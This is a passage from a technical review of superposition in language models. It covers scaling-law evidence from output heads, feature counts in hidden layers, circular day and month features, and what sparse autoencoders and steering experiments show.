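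Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the heads of open models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a nonzero row, and the vocabularies were much larger than the number of dimensions, so the tokens overlap. Nonzero rows are almost unavoidable, because a token with a zero row would get the same score in every context. The finding still rules out a head that represents only as many tokens as it has dimensions.

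Toy models have also been used to study scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as the model grows. Liu and colleagues first studied a version of the ReLU output model with up to 10,240 features, whose frequencies fell with their rank. In the main version, the frequency of the feature of rank i was proportional to 1/i^α. They changed the weight decay to control superposition separately from the data. Ordinary weight decay shrank the feature directions and left many at zero, while a reversed version pushed all of them towards length one.

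| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | About m, mostly the most frequent | All |
| Main source of loss | Dropped features | Interference |
| Loss as width m grows | Proportional to 1/m^(α−1), if α > 1 | Proportional to 1/m, if α is below about 1.5 |
| Effect of doubling m when α = 1.2 | Falls by 13% | Falls by 50% |

The loss under strong superposition follows from the geometry. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m, so the squared error it causes is about 1/m. Feature frequencies hardly matter unless they are very unequal. Guo and colleagues' theory gives the same dependence on width for models that represent every feature.

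In the language models, token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, so weak superposition would predict very little improvement from extra width. But Liu and colleagues found that the loss fit a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width removes about 47 percent of that term, close to the 50 percent that strong superposition predicts. For the Chinchilla models, an earlier set of language models used to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88.

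The agreement is suggestive, but wider models are usually deeper too, and extra layers also reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues assume that the contributions of width and depth to the loss fall at a similar rate, and acknowledge that they don't know how the loss depends on depth. They also fitted a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset.

Shi and colleagues also report that the average squared overlap between token rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so the result indicates that the tokens are not crowded into a small part of the space, but it does not show that training has arranged them as in the toy model. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the head, so it leaves open whether the intermediate layers are in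 superposition.

### Counting features in hidden layers

Any count of features in the hidden layers depends on the method used to find them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* applies its entropy-based count to existing SAEs for Pythia-70M. The count was highest in the second MLP layer, where about 21,000 latents were active at least occasionally. The text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, which would be about 11 for each of its 512 dimensions, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. The paper does not explain the difference.

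Both figures are far above 512, but neither is an estimate of the number of true features, because a large dictionary can raise the count by splitting features. The comparison between layers is more informative. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again before the end. The early peak fits the evidence from the phrase neurons, although the two studies measured different things.

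*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, must lie in nearly orthogonal directions, because researchers extracted millions of latents from it and it has far fewer dimensions. The paper is right that some directions must overlap if the latents are real features, since there are more latents than dimensions. But the overlaps need not be small. Several latents for slight variations of one concept could point in almost the same direction.

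*The Signs Were Always There* finds features from the signs of individual coordinates, without an SAE. It reports tens to hundreds of thousands of features per language model in 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions, which is at least about four per dimension. The median feature used 15 to 106 coordinates, depending on the model. The paper describes this capacity as combinatorial rather than geometric, because there are so many possible sets of coordinates (about 10³⁹ ways to choose 15 out of 2,560, for example).

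The number of possible labels is a poor guide to how many features a layer can use at once, because two features that share coordinates still interfere when both are active. The same paper also tested its method on toy models, where it recovered 88 to 100 percent of the represented features, including all 41 in a model with 20 dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its AUC was above 0.7. AUC is the probability that an input with the feature gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A method can meet this criterion and still make many mistakes on individual inputs.

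### How many features a linear readout can recover

A theoretical limit may be more useful than these counts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) asks how wide a layer must be if a linear probe has to recover every feature to within an error of ε. The answer must hold for every input with at most k active features. According to Shi and colleagues, a width of the order of

k² log n / ε²

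is enough for n features, and nearly as much is necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. But doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width, compared with about twice for the L1 search in sparse coding.

The square comes from the worst case. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/64. If k active features all interfere in the same direction, the false signal is about k/64, which stays below 0.2 for up to 12 features. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the typical false signal is √k/64, which stays below 0.2 for up to about 160 features. A language model may only need to keep the typical false signal small, since inputs on which all the interference adds up are rare and contribute little to its average loss, though they matter more if someone is searching for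 them.

Linear probes can also miss features that a nonlinear layer could use. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features that are either 0 or 1 and share one dimension as an antipodal pair. A linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are, while a ReLU explains nearly all of it when they are sparse. A low linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

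The two calculations show that the number of features in a language model could be very large without making the features unreadable. Neither gives the actual number for a particular model.

### Features that are not single directions

All these counts assume that each feature lies along one direction and has one strength. Engels and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that language models represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. Moving a model's representation to a different point on the circle could change its answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

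The arithmetic shows why a circle is useful. If day k is at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

then moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, whichever day comes first. Neither coordinate means much on its own, and the two always change together. We could describe the circle as two linear features, but they would take negative values and depend on each other completely. The standard toy model allows neither.

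We could also describe the days of the week as seven features in two dimensions, which would look like superposition. But nothing in the toy model would make it put Monday next to Tuesday. A dictionary with a separate latent for each day could reconstruct the activations well and still leave out the most useful fact about them, the order of the days.

This evidence contradicts the claim that all features are single directions, but many still may be. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction, and point out that a particular set of linear features can be in superposition even if other features are not linear. Researchers don't know how much of a language model's representation consists of circles and more complicated shapes, so they cannot yet convert a count of directions into a count of features.

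### Dependent and unequally sparse features

The least realistic assumption in the toy models is that features occur independently. Two-word phrases exclude one another, and other features often occur together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares feature directions in language models with human ratings of words. It finds that the overlaps between directions reflect relationships in meaning, but only for a relatively small set of features.

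Such overlaps are not necessarily harmful. If two properties usually go together, a small signal for one when the other appears may be a good guess that both are present. Measures based on squared overlaps still count this as interference, so they can overstate the damage. The pattern could be predicted from the toy experiments with correlated features, where features that occur together point in similar directions when there are too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

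In their note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues tested a more structured case with two sets of 100 features, where only features from one set could be active on a given input. Overlaps between features from different sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were very negative. This arrangement takes advantage of the fact that features from different sets are never active together. A real network has many such groups, so its features are unlikely to form the neat polygons seen when features are independent.

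The assumption of equal sparsity also fails, because with α close to 1, the thousandth most common token appears only about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Liu and colleagues found that superposition still occurs in toy models when features differ in frequency, but the more frequent features have longer vectors and smaller overlaps. In a model with m dimensions, about m²/2 features could be arranged this way, or 5,000 when m is 100, and the rest overlapped more.

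Sparsity seems to matter in transformers as it does in toy models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes transformers that only had to reverse or sort short sequences. Almost all the information these tasks require is relevant to every input, so the features are not sparse. As the researchers compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, the effective features never clearly outnumbered the dimensions. Performance got worse instead, below about 12 dimensions for reversal and 10 for sorting. The researchers think the lack of sparsity is the likely reason, which would mean that transformers do not use superposition for everything.

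### A number of features that changes

A toy model has a fixed list of features, but a language model has to learn its features, and what counts as one may depend on the level of detail we use. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the example of an SAE latent for scientists that may split into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. They argue that an explanation should match the level of detail at which the network itself distinguishes things, and that finding this level is an open problem.

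The features that single neurons represent also change with model size. Gurnee and colleagues found that some facts and contexts had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. They suggest that other features split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could distinguish abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online.

The number of features can also change during training. In a small network learning addition modulo 53, the entropy-based count fell sharply when the network began to answer new problems correctly, apparently because it had replaced many memorised answers with a compact method. The ReLU output model can also switch from storing training examples to storing features, but the experimenter chooses those features in advance.

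"Features per dimension" is hard to define for a language model because the number of dimensions is known, but the feature count depends on the stage of training, the training data and the size of the dictionary. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was training models of sparse features with tens of millions of features, and worried that it would ultimately need billions.

### Prediction instead of reconstruction

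The ReLU output model has to reproduce every feature it receives, whereas a language model has to predict the next token and can discard anything that doesn't help. The language model's loss, cross-entropy, depends on the differences between token scores, so interference that adds the same amount to every score does not change the prediction. In the toy model, each of those additions would increase the squared error.

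Liu and colleagues argue that the difference between squared error and cross-entropy matters little for scaling. They find that when the overlaps between token directions are small, the extra cross-entropy, like the squared error, is approximately proportional to the average squared overlap. This result applies to the output layer, where the model has to tell tokens apart, and does not establish what happens in earlier layers. They also suggest that cross-entropy may encourage superposition. A non-zero direction is useful even for a rare token, because negative overlap with other tokens' directions can suppress the rare token when it would be the wrong prediction. This might explain why language models represent every token without the reversed weight decay that the toy models needed.

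The choice of loss has a larger effect on computation. The network in the compressed-computation experiments learned half of its features when trained on squared error and all of them when trained on the fourth power of the error. Neither result shows how much computation in superposition a language model will learn from predicting text.

Importance is also different in a language model: the experimenter doesn't assign it, as in a toy model, and a feature matters through its effect on later predictions. The French neuron had such an effect, which the researchers showed by removing it. A probe may find a property that has no such effect. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* defines a feature by the text alone, so its method can test whether a property is readable without testing whether the model uses it. This definition is reasonable for studying storage, but it would give a misleading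 list of what a model relies on.

### What sparse autoencoders add

SAEs provide the most ambitious test of whether the toy models' account of superposition holds in language models. Greenspan and colleagues describe SAEs as a theoretical idea that researchers checked in toy models and then scaled up into a practical tool. The largest well-known example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an update of a 2024 Anthropic report. The researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for people, places, errors in code and many abstract topics. One latent responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

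Steering experiments like this one are stronger evidence than a plausible description. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the texts that most strongly activate a direction in a language model and found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. An investigator who reads only the strongest examples can therefore see a pattern that has no meaning in the model. Steering along a random direction would be much less likely to produce the specific change that the bridge latent did.

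But steering does not show that a latent's direction is the true feature's direction. Suppose the two have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding ten units along the latent's direction adds six units of the true feature, which may be enough to change the output. It also adds eight units at right angles to the feature, spread over any other features represented there. This is one reason SAEs with nearly random columns could do well on causal editing.

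Different dictionaries can also explain the same activations. The scientist latent and the three latents for individual scientists may both be useful, and absorption can leave a general latent with unexplained gaps. Researchers cannot choose between dictionaries by reconstruction alone. Shi and colleagues therefore separate four questions: whether researchers can read a feature's value, whether they have found its direction, whether the network uses the feature, and whether they can predict what the network will do in situations that the explanation was not fitted to. Steering mainly tests whether the network uses a feature. It provides little evidence about whether the dictionary is complete, which an inspector would need to know to conclude that a dangerous feature is absent.

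There is some evidence that SAEs recover structure that several networks share. Two networks can represent the same features in different directions, so they may score low on common measures of similarity. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 work in which the latents of SAEs trained separately on vision and language models were more alike than the original activations. In a synthetic case, an autoencoder trained with the true features restored the similarity. The greater agreement in the real models is encouraging, but two SAEs could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

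### Tests on practical tasks

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing this on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers compared classifiers that used SAE latents with ordinary linear probes trained on the model's activations. The SAE classifiers did worse, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. The team decided to lower the priority of basic SAE research.

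This is strong evidence against using an SAE where labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about superposition. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including information that the SAE's reconstruction has lost, and it does not need a correct list of all other features. Probes trained with labels also detected features better than any standard SAE on synthetic data, where the activations really were sums of sparse features. A poor result on a practical task may therefore be due to the SAE rather than to a mistake in the picture of features as overlapping directions.

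SAEs are more clearly useful when nobody knows what to look for. Someone has to think of harmful intent before training a probe for it, but an SAE's dictionary may contain a latent that nobody expected. The 2025 position paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns makes this argument. The DeepMind test did not measure discovery, so its results are compatible with this argument.

Work from 2026 strengthens the negative results without settling the matter. Fully trained SAEs often scored only slightly better than ones with nearly random directions, and an audit found that several popular evaluations could not identify the better SAEs. These findings also weaken earlier positive results that relied on the same evaluations. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings. In each setting, the useful comparison is with the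 simplest alternative, such as a probe, a prompt change or a direction calculated from a few examples.

### The remedies at language-model scale

SAEs are the only remedy that has been tested extensively on large language models. They can be trained on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but how well they work depends on the task, and nobody can check their dictionaries against a complete list of true features.

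The evidence for an L1 penalty on a network's own activations comes from toy models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they expected extending the penalty to real networks to be possible but not trivial, and to greatly reduce performance. Language models can produce facts about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, so superposition may let a model store far more than would be expected from its width. The closest test on language models used weight-sparse transformers, which restrict connections as well as activations. It produced simpler circuits but needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

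The output layer gives a rough idea of how much larger a model would need to be to avoid superposition entirely. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions would need to be about 12 times wider to give every token an orthogonal direction. Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grows roughly as the width to the power of 2.52. At that rate, a model 12 times wider would have about 500 times as many parameters. This extrapolates far beyond the models they studied, and a different architecture might avoid some of the increase. But it suggests that reducing superposition modestly is more realistic than eliminating it.

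Liu and colleagues instead suggest that if superposition lowers the loss at a given width, developers should encourage it, for example by keeping the directions at a fixed length. They cite nGPT, an architecture that does this and trains faster, though its gains could have other causes. Training methods that improve a model's efficiency may therefore make its features harder to separate.

There is even less evidence about how adversarial training affects superposition in language models. Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi, and Bereska and colleagues measured its effect only in toy models and image classifiers. We can't predict from their results what would happen in a language model, especially since superposition increased in some image classifiers and decreased in others. Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images, because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts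 but has to replace whole tokens, unless the training method perturbs the activations directly.

The comparison suggested for a classifier's final layer could also be made in the language-model head, with token rows in place of class directions. It would have to account for the possibility that the rows of related tokens overlap for good reason.
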